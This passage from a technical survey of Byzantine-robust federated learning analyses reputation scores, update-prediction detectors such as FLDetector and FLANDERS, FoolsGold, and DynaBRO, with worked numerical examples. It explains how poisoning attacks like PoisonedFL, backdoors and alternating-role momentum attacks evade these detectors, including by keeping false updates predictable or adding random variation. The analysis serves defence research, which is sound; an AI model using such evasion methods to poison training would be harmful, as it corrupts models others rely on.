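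Even with this clear separation, attackers keep considerable influence. If 20 per cent of participants score 0.40, the rest score 0.85 and all hold equal amounts of data, the low scorers still have 10.5 per cent of the total weight. The averaging step also does not limit the length of an update, so one very large false update could ruin the average despite its low weight. The network would then depend on its members to vote down the resulting model.

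When 20 per cent of participants reversed their gradients, the system reached 72.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. FLTrust, which relies on a central server with its own trusted data, reached 73.1 per cent, and the best competing decentralised method reached 71.4 per cent. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the paper does not claim the small differences are significant. Under the Baruch attack, the system reached 67.3 per cent and Krum reached 58.4 per cent.

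Reputation also improved selection. With random selection, 71.8 per cent of rounds finished on time and produced an acceptable model. Choosing participants by their hardware alone raised this to about 83 per cent, and adding reputation raised it to 91.9 per cent. But these participants were unreliable throughout, and the theorem assumes that behaviour never changes. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* lists "reputation farming", in which attackers first earn trust, as a problem that still needs formal analysis.

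### Losing reputation by sharing a round with an attacker

Judging a whole round at once inevitably punishes some honest clients. Assumpcao and Villas accept this because they want the server to use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates. The server therefore applies the same factor to every client in a round, 0.85 after a bad round and 1.2 after a good one.

In their test with 12 clients, six trained in each round, so every round that the attacker spoiled also lowered the reputations of five honest clients. The honest clients' reputations still stayed at or above 0.85. The attacker's fell to about 0.05, which takes about 18 spoiled rounds if its reputation never recovers in between.

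This works less well with more attackers. An honest client loses reputation on balance if attackers spoil more than about 53 per cent of its rounds. With six clients drawn at random from a large federation, that happens once attackers make up about 14 per cent of its clients. The attackers' reputations would fall even faster, so the server could still favour honest clients, but a low reputation would no longer be strong evidence of dishonesty.

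The scheme also relies on clients to report honestly the model's loss on their own data. The server averages nine such reports to judge the previous round, then picks the six clients with the highest losses to train next. An attacker could report a huge loss to make a good round look bad and secure a place in the next one. Assumpcao and Villas tested only attackers that corrupted their gradients.

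### A score can only reflect the test behind it

All these scores depend on how often a client passes a test, which can differ from how often it behaves honestly. If honest clients pass a weak test more often than attackers do, repeating the test can make up for much of its weakness. Suppose a test flags 30 per cent of attackers' updates and 10 per cent of honest ones. One result is weak evidence, but after 400 rounds the undiscounted scores are close to 0.7 and 0.9, with standard deviations of only about 0.02. Discounting older results reduces this benefit. With λ = 0.95, the standard deviations never fall below about 0.07 for attackers and 0.05 for honest clients, so the two groups' scores continue to overlap.

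Counting passed checks cannot separate attackers from honest workers if both pass equally often, and it favours the attackers if they pass more often. In the SafeguardSGD experiments, Zeno passed workers that sent old gradients more often than it passed honest workers. Undiscounted beta scores based on these verdicts would settle at 0.63 for the attackers and 0.58 for the honest workers.

In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) measured how closely reputation follows the underlying test. They ran several filters against a backdoor attack with 20 workers, six of them malicious, and recorded how often each filter flagged attackers and honest workers. They then used these rates to simulate each worker's reputation, a running average that combines the filter's verdicts with a measure of how typical the worker's updates are. The table gives their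 results for a set of clothing images, where each worker holds different data.

| Filter | Attackers flagged | Honest workers flagged | Attackers' reputation | Honest workers' reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 96% | 26% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| FLAME (clustering) | 96% | 41% | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| AutoDFL (validation data) | 49% | 29% | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| DeepSight (clustering) | 0% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.97 |
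| R2-NNM (nearest neighbours and reputation) | 96% | 26% | 0.10 | 0.82 |

DeepSight detected no attackers, and the attackers ended with a reputation of 0.76, almost as high as that of honest workers under AutoDFL. FLAME detected nearly all of them, but its false alarms lowered honest workers' reputation to 0.68. A server that invited only workers with a reputation above 0.7 would admit the average attacker under DeepSight and turn away the average honest worker under FLAME.

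R2-NNM, Bouchiha and Blanc's own filter, averages each update with those of its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to workers with good reputations, and then applies MultiKrum. Without reputations, the filter flagged almost exactly the same shares of attackers and honest workers. This is unsurprising, because the reputations came from the filter's own earlier decisions and the server had no other evidence to correct them with.

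## Comparing a client's update with what its past predicts

Most of the tests behind reputation scores compare a client with other clients or rely on the server's own data. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each client with its own past. An honest client runs the same procedure on the same data every round, so its next update should be predictable from its last one and the change in the global model. An attacker that invents its updates need not follow this pattern. The server can therefore predict each update and distrust clients that repeatedly depart from the prediction.

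### How one update follows from the last

Suppose a client's loss is ½x², so its gradient equals x. If the server moves the model from 2.0 to 1.9, the client's gradient also falls from 2.0 to 1.9. The server can predict this new gradient without the client's data if it knows the previous gradient and the curvature of the loss, which is 1 here.

With many parameters, the curvature becomes a matrix called the Hessian, which describes how each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. If x(t) is the global model in round t and g_i(t) is client i's gradient there, the mean value theorem gives

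g_i(t) = g_i(t−1) + H_i(t) · (x(t) − x(t−1)).

H_i(t) is client i's Hessian, averaged along the straight line between the two models. The relation is exact if the client uses all its data and the data stay the same. The server already has the client's previous gradient and both models, so it lacks only the Hessian. For ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, the Hessian has about 73 billion entries.

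### FLDetector step by step

FLDetector avoids building the matrix and uses one approximate Hessian for all clients:

1. The server records how the global model and the aggregated update changed over the last N rounds. From these changes, a standard optimisation method called L-BFGS estimates the product of the Hessian and any given vector.
2. The server predicts each client's update by taking its previous update and adding the estimated Hessian times the latest change in the global model.
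3. It measures the distance between the predicted and actual updates, and divides each client's distance by the total for all clients.
4. It averages these shares over the last N rounds to get the client's suspicion score.
5. It uses the gap statistic, a method for estimating the number of clusters, to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, k-means clustering splits them in two, and the server treats the group with the higher average score as malicious.
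6. It removes that group and restarts training with the remaining clients.

The division in step 3 makes the scores add up to one, so a high score means that a client is less predictable than the others, even if all of them are easy to predict.

### What honest clients must be like

The prediction works only if the loss is smooth. For example, if a client's loss is |x|, its gradient is −1 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive. The gradient jumps by 2 when the model crosses zero, and the server can't predict the jump from earlier rounds. The model must also change slowly, because the server estimates the current Hessian from past rounds. The client's data must stay the same, and the server needs enough past rounds to estimate the Hessian and average the scores.

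Zhang and colleagues prove that attackers have higher expected scores than honest clients, but under narrower conditions. They assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, that the server uses plain averaging with a small enough learning rate, and that the attackers reverse their updates in every round.

Small batches make gradients noisy, which makes even this simple attack hard to detect. In the example, an attacker that reverses its gradient sends −2.0 and then −1.9. The server predicts −2.0 − 0.1 = −2.1 for the second update, so the attacker's error is 0.2, while an honest client's error is zero. If each gradient contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, the error includes the noise from both rounds. The typical error is then 1.41 for an honest client and 1.43 for the attacker, and averaging over ten rounds would not reliably separate them. FLDetector therefore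 works best when honest updates contain little noise or when attackers behave erratically.

### An honest client with new data

Because the method requires unchanging data, the server can remove an honest client whose data changes. Suppose ten honest clients each have a loss of ½x² and a typical prediction error of 0.1. In one round, the owner of one client's phone adds many photographs, which changes that client's loss to ½(x − 3)². Its gradient drops from x to x − 3, so the prediction is off by about 3.

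In that round, the client accounts for 3/3.9 = 77 per cent of the total error, and each of the others for 2.6 per cent. In the other nine rounds of a ten-round window, every client accounts for 10 per cent.

| Client | Share of error in the round of the change | Share in each of the other nine rounds | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client with new data | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| Each of the other nine | 0.026 | 0.10 | 0.093 |

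The scores form two clear groups, and the server removes the client with new data, even though its updates would have been predictable again one round later.

An attacker that had sent x − 3 from the start would have passed, because the suspicion score detects changes in behaviour rather than harm. It would have pulled the model towards 3 in every round, but each of its gradients could have been predicted exactly from the one before.

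In *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need*, Gupta and colleagues (2022) try to separate unreliable clients from malicious ones using both a long and a short history of each client's gradients. They report that their method, MUD-HoG, can handle federations in which up to 47.5 per cent of clients are malicious and 10 per cent are unreliable.

### Mixed results in tests

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer. By default, 28 per cent of clients were malicious. The attacks were Baruch and colleagues' small-shift attack, an attack optimised to mislead the aggregation rule, and two kinds of backdoor. Zhang and colleagues reported that FLDetector identified malicious clients accurately, and that accurate models could then be trained on the remaining clients using robust aggregation rules.

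Some later tests support this. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) trained models with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, selecting a tenth of all clients each round. Under four of the attacks, FLDetector's final error matched the error without an attack to two decimal places on four datasets, and differed by 0.12 percentage points on the fifth. The matching errors are what one would expect if the server had removed every fake client and retrained the model.

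In other tests, FLDetector did no better than chance. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, made 20 of 100 clients malicious, and only 18 to 22 per cent of the clients that FLDetector flagged were malicious. However, the attacker chose new malicious clients at random each round. FLDetector averages each client's errors over several rounds, which helps only if the same clients remain malicious. This could explain much of the difference in results, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

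Differences between clients' data also cause errors. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers, and attributed this to such differences. One likely reason is that FLDetector uses the same estimated Hessian for every client. Suppose the estimated curvature is 1, but one honest client's loss has a curvature of 10. Each time the model moves by 0.1, that client's gradient changes by 1 instead of the predicted 0.1, an error of 0.9.

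### Forecasting the global model: Robust-FL

Robust-FL, which Li, Wan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Shielding Federated Learning: Mitigating Byzantine Attacks with Less Constraints*, forecasts the next global model instead of each client's update. The server keeps a running average s of past global models and a second running average r of the values of s. With their preferred weight of 0.8 on the newest value, it updates both as follows:

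s ← 0.8x + 0.2s, then r ← 0.8s + 0.2r.

The forecast is 6s − 5r. Suppose x has fallen by 0.1 every round and is now 2.0. The averages lag behind, at s = 2.025 and r = 2.05, so the forecast is 12.15 − 10.25 = 1.9, which continues the trend exactly.

The server then measures how far each client's model is from the forecast. It uses k-means to split the clients into two groups by distance and averages the models in the nearer group. The published algorithm always makes this split, so it discards some honest clients even when nobody is attacking.

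If attackers dominated the first rounds, the forecast would reflect their updates. The server therefore trains the initial model on a few public images, 10 for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Robust-FL reached about 98 per cent accuracy when 40 to 60 per cent of the 30 clients used false labels. On CIFAR-10, when 30 or 40 per cent of clients used the Baruch attack, most competing methods were 10 to 15 per cent less accurate than Robust-FL.

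Accuracy depends heavily on the weight given to the newest model. When half the MNIST clients used false labels, accuracy after 30 rounds was 96 per cent with a weight of 0.8, 83 per cent with 0.9 and below 45 per cent with weights under 0.3. A server that doesn't know what attack to expect would have no obvious way to choose the weight.

Robust-FL keeps no record of individual clients, so it is permutation-invariant. By Theorem II, the clients' messages alone therefore cannot guarantee that it avoids the lasting error. Any such guarantee would have to rely on the public images, which the server uses only at the start.

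### Forecasting every client's model: FLANDERS

FLANDERS, the method of Gabrielli and colleagues, forecasts all the clients' models together. The server arranges them in a matrix Θ(t), with one column per client and one row per parameter, and assumes that

Θ(t) ≈ A · Θ(t−1) · B.

The matrix A describes how each parameter depends on the previous values of all the parameters. B lets the server use one client's past to help predict another's model. The server fits A and B to recent rounds, makes a forecast and keeps the k clients whose models are closest to it.

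If the server fitted the matrices A and B to a persistent attacker's false models, it could learn to predict them. FLANDERS therefore replaces each rejected model with an earlier model from the same client or with the current global model before refitting the matrices. A client whose model was rejected can contribute again as soon as its models fit the forecast.

Gabrielli and colleagues tested whether honest models are more predictable than malicious ones. They followed one honest client and one malicious client on MNIST for 50 rounds and measured how much information each client's model gave about its next one. The honest client was significantly more predictable under all four attacks, though the evidence was weakest for the Baruch attack. This supports the idea, but one honest client on an easy task cannot show how much predictability varies between honest clients.

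In the main experiments, FLANDERS identified attackers far better than FLDetector. The table lists the percentage of clients flagged by each method that were malicious. The optimised attack searches for the false update that moves the aggregate farthest from its honest value.

| Dataset and attack | FLDetector, 20% malicious | FLANDERS, 20% malicious | FLDetector, 80% malicious | FLANDERS, 80% malicious |
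|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Baruch attack | 22 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| MNIST, optimised attack | 20 | 13 | 80 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, Baruch attack | 21 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, optimised attack | 22 | 58 | 80 | 100 |

FLANDERS did worse than chance against the optimised attack on MNIST when 20 per cent of clients were malicious, but caught every attacker when 80 per cent were. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that the optimised attack produces more extreme models when it controls most clients, which makes them easier to detect. When 80 per cent of clients used the Baruch attack on MNIST, accuracy was 84 per cent with FLANDERS and 11 per cent with plain averaging.

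These figures probably overstate what FLANDERS could do in practice. In every test, the percentage of flagged clients that were malicious equalled the percentage of malicious clients that were flagged. This can happen only if the server flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers. Gabrielli and colleagues say FLANDERS does not need to know the number of attackers, but the server must still choose k, and in these tests it apparently had the right value.

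All 100 clients also took part in every round. If the server instead selected a tenth of them at random, only about one selected client in ten would have taken part in the previous round. For the others, the server would have no forecast and would use the distance from the current global model, which an attacker can easily keep small.

*How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) objects that FLANDERS requires too much computation and memory for large models. With ten million parameters, the matrix A would have 100 trillion entries. Gabrielli and colleagues avoid this by sampling 500 parameters, which reduces A to 250,000 entries. However, the server then leaves almost all of each client's model unchecked.

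### Looking for copies: FoolsGold

FoolsGold sums each client's updates over time and compares the sums between clients to find sybils, the many identities of a single attacker. A prediction from a sybil's own past could miss it, because each sybil may behave consistently. But all the sybils train the model towards the same false goal, so their sums tend to be similar.

The server calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. Suppose two colluders have totals of (3, 1) and (3, 2), and an honest client has a total of (−1, 3). The colluders' similarity is 0.96, while the honest client's highest similarity to either of them is 0.26. The server then sets the weights in three steps:

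1. It reduces the similarity of any client that merely resembles a more suspicious one. The honest client's value falls from 0.26 to 0.26 × 0.26/0.96 = 0.07. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* calls this step pardoning.
2. It subtracts each client's highest similarity from 1 and rescales the results so that the largest is 1. The honest client gets 1 and each colluder gets 0.04.
3. It applies a logarithmic function that pushes low values towards 0 and high values towards 1. Here the colluders end up with no weight at all.

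An attacker who uses more copies of a fake client is easier to detect. In one MNIST experiment, 990 fake clients tried to teach the model to read the digit 1 as 7, against only ten honest clients, and FoolsGold prevented the attack. Without a defence, two fake clients were enough to make the model misread 96.2 per cent of the 1s. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because the server had no copies to find. In one such test, it also penalised an honest client for seeming to collude with the attacker.

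These experiments provide little evidence about the value of a long record, because the researchers turned off the accumulated history in their main evaluation. Adding up updates could even hurt honest clients with similar data, since FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar. Suppose two clients share a constant true gradient of length 1, and each client's gradient also contains independent noise of length 10 each round. In one round, their typical similarity is about 0.01. Over 1,000 rounds, the shared part adds up to 1,000 and the noise to about 316, so the similarity rises to about 0.91. Differences between clients' data, which make predictions less reliable, therefore help FoolsGold.

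The comparisons also require a lot of computation and memory when there are many clients. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server must store the clients' models. With 1,000 clients, there are 499,500 pairs to compare.

### Attackers that are easy to predict

Prediction fails if attackers are as consistent as honest clients. Xie and colleagues showed this with PoisonedFL, an attack in which fake clients push the model in the same arbitrary direction throughout training. The fake clients see only the global models that the server sends out, and they weaken their updates if earlier ones seem to have had no effect. Many older attacks choose a new direction each round, so their updates partly cancel out. In one of them, more than 35 per cent of the entries in a false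 update changed sign from one round to the next.

A fake client that pushes steadily in one direction can even be more predictable than an honest one. In the earlier example, the curvature is 1 and the model moves from 2.0 to 1.9. A fake client that sends −2 in both rounds has a prediction error of 0.1, while an honest client with noisy gradients has a typical error of 1.41. Since FLDetector treats the less predictable group as malicious, it could remove honest clients and keep the fake ones.

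The table shows the percentage of test examples that models trained with FLDetector misclassified. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records. Min-Max and Min-Sum are older attacks that push the false updates as far as possible while keeping them within the spread of the honest ones.

| Dataset | No attack | Baruch attack | Min-Max | Min-Sum | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.7 | 6.7 | 95.2 | 99.7 | 90.0 |
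| FashionMNIST | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Purchase | 16.7 | 37.1 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | 37.8 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| FEMNIST | 30.0 | 36.0 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 91.3 |

PoisonedFL reduced every model to roughly random guessing. Min-Max and Min-Sum often did as much damage without deliberately keeping their updates in the same direction from round to round, but in these tests their attackers could read every honest client's update. Both attacks build false updates around the honest aggregate, which is less noisy than any one client's update. This may have made the false updates more predictable than honest ones.

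FLDetector sometimes increased the error. On MNIST, the error under the Min-Max attack was 95.2 per cent with FLDetector and 8.5 per cent with the coordinate-wise median alone. Without an attack, the two methods had identical errors on four of the five datasets, which suggests that Xie and colleagues combined FLDetector with the median. The median would fail like this if the server had removed enough honest clients to leave the attackers in the majority.

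The problem also affects methods that don't use prediction. Under PoisonedFL, the median alone had an error of 86.5 per cent on MNIST. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, including plain averaging, the attack reduced the model to near-random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases. ByzantineSGD's running totals expose this kind of steady push, but when clients hold different data, honest clients' totals also drift steadily.

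Xie and colleagues also tried two detectors designed to detect PoisonedFL. One flagged clients whose updates kept the same direction for too long, and the other flagged clients whose updates were too similar to one another's, much as FoolsGold does. Both caught the original attack but failed once the attackers added some random variation, even though the second detector was given the exact number of fake clients. The variation made the attack only slightly less effective.

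The attacker must create many fake clients. This is realistic in a system open to any phone, but Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it would be much harder among a few verified hospitals or banks.

### Newer sources of comparison

Several recent defences compare updates with something other than a forecast from the client's own past. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that existing detectors, including FLDetector, often misclassify honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together. In its method, SafeFL, the server generates a dataset and tests the clients' models on it. A malicious client then cannot pass merely by repeating its past behaviour, but the result depends on how well the generated data represent the clients' real data.

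*GShield* (2025) learns what normal updates look like during an initial "Safe Round" phase, in which it assumes that no client is malicious. It presents the method as needing no prior knowledge of attackers, but this is a strong assumption about when they arrive. If attackers take part in the initial phase, the server may learn to treat their updates as normal. It could also treat an honest client's updates as abnormal if that client's data change later, as in the example of the new photographs.

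Memory remains an obstacle for methods that store many past updates. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) found that full gradients took too much memory, so it reduced each update to 128 numbers. Its main method looks for unusual differences between several copies of the model. The paper compares this with a method it calls "Flanders", which stores recent updates and measures how far each one lies from a robust centre. This version makes no forecast, so its results can't show whether the matrix forecast in the original FLANDERS works for language models.

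## When honest workers turn Byzantine or change identity

The server files every record under a worker's name. The record is evidence about the next message only if the same machine still uses that name and still behaves as it did before. This can fail in five ways:

| What happens | Why the record misleads |
|---|---|
| An attacker takes over an honest worker midway | The good record now protects an attacker |
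| A fault comes and goes | The worker is useful again, but its record is still bad |
| An honest worker and a Byzantine one exchange names | Each inherits the other's record |
| One attacker runs many workers (sybils) | One opponent has many separate records |
| A removed attacker rejoins under a new name | The bad record stays with the old name |

Most theory assumes that none of these changes happen. Even *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (August 2026), in which clients move around and gain and lose neighbours, keeps the same clients Byzantine throughout training.

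A reputation score can fall after a worker is taken over, but the drop takes time. In a test in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), a fifth of the clients began reversing their gradients in round 10. Their scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients stayed above 0.85. Some attackers regained reputation around rounds 40 to 50 by sending honest updates. The paper argues that its running average, which gives past behaviour a weight of 0.9, prevents a quick recovery, but ten rounds of perfect scores would raise a plain running average with that weight from 0.3 to 0.76.

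A worker can still hold corrupted data after a temporary fault ends. *Optimal Storage under Unsynchronized Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2017) defines a process as "cured" when it follows the protocol again but its stored state is still invalid. Wang, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents*, study the same problem in networks whose members try to agree on a value. The problem also affects worker momentum, because a recovered worker's running average still contains the false gradients from when it was faulty.

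### If the Byzantine workers change every round

In the two-world example, the server could recognise the attacked world because the same tenth of the workers always sent the large messages. Suppose instead that a new random tenth is Byzantine in each round. After 100 rounds, every worker has sent about ten large messages, just as in the noisy world, so counting each worker's large messages no longer helps. This is why Karimireddy and colleagues say that their lower bound applies to every algorithm if the Byzantine set can change freely.

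Under these conditions, using a record of workers' past behaviour can do more harm than good. After 44 rounds, about 99 of 100 workers will have been Byzantine at least once. A server that permanently removed each worker it caught would soon have almost none left.

The main argument for memoryless rules is that they tolerate changes in which workers are Byzantine. The median needs only a limit on how many workers are Byzantine in the current round, whether or not they are the same ones as before. Distributed computing has long studied opponents that can switch machines. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2016) describes one that compromises a limited number of machines at any time but can change which ones between rounds. Against such an opponent, a memoryless rule leaves a lasting but limited error. A method with a long memory can remove this error if identities are stable,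 but can fail completely if they are not.

### Taking turns against worker momentum

Dorfman and colleagues demonstrate such a failure with three workers, only one of which is Byzantine at a time. Suppose each worker's running average gives the newest gradient a weight of 0.01, and the workers take turns attacking for about 33 rounds each. At the start of its turn, a worker adds a vector 100v to one gradient, which shifts its running average by v. It then adds v to every later gradient in its turn to keep the shift in place.

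After the worker becomes honest, the shift shrinks by only 1 per cent per round, so about half of it is left when the worker's next turn begins 67 rounds later. Once each worker has had a turn, all three averages are wrong by at least 0.48v in every round, even though two of the three workers are honest. No robust rule can correct this, because none of the averages is right, and the attacker can make v as large as it likes.

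Dorfman and colleagues tested the attack on a simple two-parameter loss for 3,000 rounds. The final error grew with v at every momentum setting. They saw no such pattern when the same worker attacked throughout.

In theory, the attack requires workers to change roles only about √T times, because the weight on the newest gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Dorfman and colleagues designed DynaBRO (Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Optimization) to withstand that many changes.

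### How far back each method looks

DynaBRO reduces the risk by using very little history. The table gives Dorfman and colleagues' estimates of how much history affects one update. Its examples ignore constants and logarithmic factors in the momentum window.

| Method | History used | Example for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | T | 1,000,000 rounds |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | 5,600 rounds |
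| Worker momentum | √T | 1,000 rounds |
| DynaBRO | log T on average | about 20 gradients, all from the current round |

SafeguardSGD lets workers change roles only at window boundaries, whereas DynaBRO keeps no record of any worker from one round to the next. But DynaBRO combines several gradients from the same worker within a round, so workers must keep their roles throughout each round.

### Large batches at random

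Very large batches would also shrink the noise that attackers hide in, without requiring a long memory. But Dorfman and colleagues calculate that every batch would need about as many gradients as there are training rounds, so over 1,000 rounds each worker would compute around a million gradients. DynaBRO uses multi-level Monte Carlo estimation to get nearly the same benefit with only occasional large batches.

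Dorfman and colleagues' basic algorithm runs each round as follows:

1. The server draws a batch size N from 2, 4, 8 and so on, choosing each size with probability 1/N.
2. Each worker computes N gradients at the current model. It sends its first gradient, the average of its first N/2 gradients and the average of all N.
3. The server applies a robust rule, such as the median, separately to each of these three sets of vectors. Call the results h(1), h(N/2) and h(N).
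4. The server moves the model against

g = h(1) + N × (h(N) − h(N/2)).

If N is larger than T, the server uses h(1) alone.

Suppose T = 1,000, so the largest usable batch is 512. The true gradient is 2, and attackers can shift the median by 0.4 when each worker uses one gradient. Larger batches contain less noise to hide in, so the shift falls to 0.4/√N. Leaving out the remaining random noise, the most common draws give:

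| Batch size N | Probability | h(N/2) | h(N) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.400 | 2.283 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2.283 | 2.200 | 2.07 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 2.200 | 2.141 | 1.93 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 2.141 | 2.100 | 1.74 |

If the server draws N = 8, for example, each worker computes eight gradients and sends the first, the average of the first four, and the average of all eight. The medians are 2.4, 2.2 and 2.141, so g = 2.4 + 8 × (2.141 − 2.2) = 1.93.

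A single value of g can be far off. For example, the rare draw of N = 512 gives −1.35. But the average over all draws is 2.018, exactly what the server would get by using batches of 512 every time. The factor N cancels the probability 1/N, so the average of g is h(1) plus the differences h(2) − h(1), h(4) − h(2) and so on up to h(512) − h(256). This sum equals h(512) because the other terms cancel.

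The attackers' average shift therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.018, while each worker computes only about nine gradients per round. However, the updates vary more from round to round, and Dorfman and colleagues' bound on this variance grows in proportion to log T.

### Changes within a round

The basic algorithm allows any number of changes between rounds, even if the whole Byzantine set is replaced each time. This doesn't contradict Karimireddy and colleagues, because in their setting each worker sends only one gradient before the set can change. If the set changed after every gradient, every DynaBRO round would contain a change, since N is at least 2.

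Changes within a round are harder to handle. They can happen if an attacker has poisoned some of a worker's data, so that some of its random samples give false gradients and others give honest ones. Suppose ten workers each average N = 8 gradients, and a different worker is Byzantine for each of the eight. Only one worker is Byzantine at a time, but eight of the ten full averages contain a false gradient. The median can then be badly wrong, and the server multiplies the error by 8.

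DynaBRO's full version adds a fail-safe filter. The server applies the correction only if the distance between h(N) and h(N/2) is at most

(1 + √2) × √Γ × CV/√N, where C = √(8 ln(16m²T)) and Γ = 2κ + 1/m.

As before, V is the hard bound on honest noise and κ measures the robust rule's worst error. If the distance is larger, the server uses h(1). Because h(1) contains only one gradient from each worker, it cannot mix a worker's honest and false gradients.

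The filter is loose. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, 1,000 rounds and the smallest possible κ, the limit for N = 8 is 8.1V, so a correction that passes can be up to about 65V long after the server multiplies it by 8. But the filter does limit the damage, and very large corrections are rare because large values of N are rare. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in a round with a change is at most of order ΓV², up to logarithmic factors.

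### How many changes training can absorb

Let R be the number of rounds in which the Byzantine set changes partway through. A round counts once whether one worker changes or all of them do. With the loss's smoothness and starting value treated as constants, the average squared gradient is at most of order

V√(Γ/T) + ΓV²R/T,

again up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the rate for a fixed Byzantine set, and the second is the cost of the changes. If V is also treated as a constant, the changes don't slow the rate as long as R is at most about √(T/Γ). With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and a million rounds, that is roughly 2,000 rounds at best. Training still converges with more changes if R grows more slowly than T. If 1 per cent of rounds contain a change however long training lasts, an error of order 0.01ΓV² may remain.

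A second version uses the median-filtered mean, the rule derived from ByzantineSGD, and adjusts the step size automatically. The server no longer needs the smoothness of the loss or the Byzantine fraction as inputs, though it still needs V. The first term now has α² + 1/m in place of Γ, so the rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. But the number of changes this version can tolerate at that rate falls to about √((α² + 1/m)T), or roughly 140 in the same example. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether automatic adjustment necessarily makes training less robust to changes.

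Both versions assume that all workers draw from the same data distribution. Applying the method directly to workers with different data gives weaker bounds.

### DynaBRO in experiments

Dorfman and colleagues first trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers, using the trimmed mean at the server. Eight workers were Byzantine and reversed their gradients, and a new random eight replaced them every K rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable across K = 5, 10, 20 and 100, and when the set never changed. Worker momentum with β = 0.99 failed even at K = 100, while β = 0.9 still worked well at K = 20. This fits the length of momentum's memory, which is roughly 100 rounds for β = 0.99 and 10 for β = 0.9.

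Short-memory momentum (β = 0.9) slightly outperformed DynaBRO at K = 100. It also did reasonably well at K = 5 when the attackers used the Baruch attack and the server used the geometric median.

On CIFAR-10, each of 25 workers could turn Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds. The attackers sent a small negative multiple of the honest workers' average, and the server used the coordinate-wise median.

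| Chance of turning Byzantine per round | Duration | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 rounds | Momentum with β = 0.9, slightly |
| 1% | 50 rounds | DynaBRO, clearly |
| 5% | 10 rounds | DynaBRO, clearly |

By a simple calculation, about a tenth of the workers would be Byzantine at any one time in the first case, and a third or more in the other two. Byzantine workers were sometimes in the majority, which violates the theory's assumptions, but Dorfman and colleagues found similar results when they capped the Byzantine share at 48 per cent.

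All methods used the same total number of gradients, but the comparison may still favour DynaBRO. Its rounds averaged about seven batches per worker, compared with one for momentum. If K counts each method's own rounds, as the description suggests, the Byzantine set changed fewer times in DynaBRO's runs. The experiments also left out the fail-safe filter and changed the Byzantine set only between rounds, so they did not test how DynaBRO handles changes within a round.

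Bant, a later method by Molodtsov and colleagues, also allows the honest workers to change, but it relies on validation data and does not directly improve on DynaBRO's rates.

### The price of cheap names

DynaBRO still needs a majority of the registered names to belong to honest workers. If ten honest workers take part and one attacker registers eleven names, the attacker controls the median. New names also let an attacker escape a bad record. Under the beta reputation system, a client with a very low score can return under a new name with a score of 0.5. If every client starts with full reputation, a new name restores full reputation. A server therefore cannot effectively punish a client by giving it a score lower than a newcomer's.

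Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much this problem harms an online community. In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each period, a share r of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

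When players keep permanent names, the threat of punishment in the next period sustains almost complete cooperation. A player who can change names at will can defect, gain 1 and return as a newcomer. To deter this, the community has to treat newcomers worse than established players. With r = 0.1, established players must defect against newcomers about 58 per cent of the time, which lowers the average payoff from 1 to 1 − r/(2 − r), or about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

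Game-theoretic models of reputation often assume that players respond to rewards, but a saboteur may not care about losing them. Making newcomers wait can still limit how often a saboteur attacks.

### Making newcomers earn trust

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) puts new participants on probation. They compute gradients as usual but cannot combine other participants' vectors or check their work. To become trusted, a newcomer must submit a set number of consecutive gradients that randomly chosen participants approve. The number should be large enough for training to recover from an attack and make progress before a banned attacker can return.

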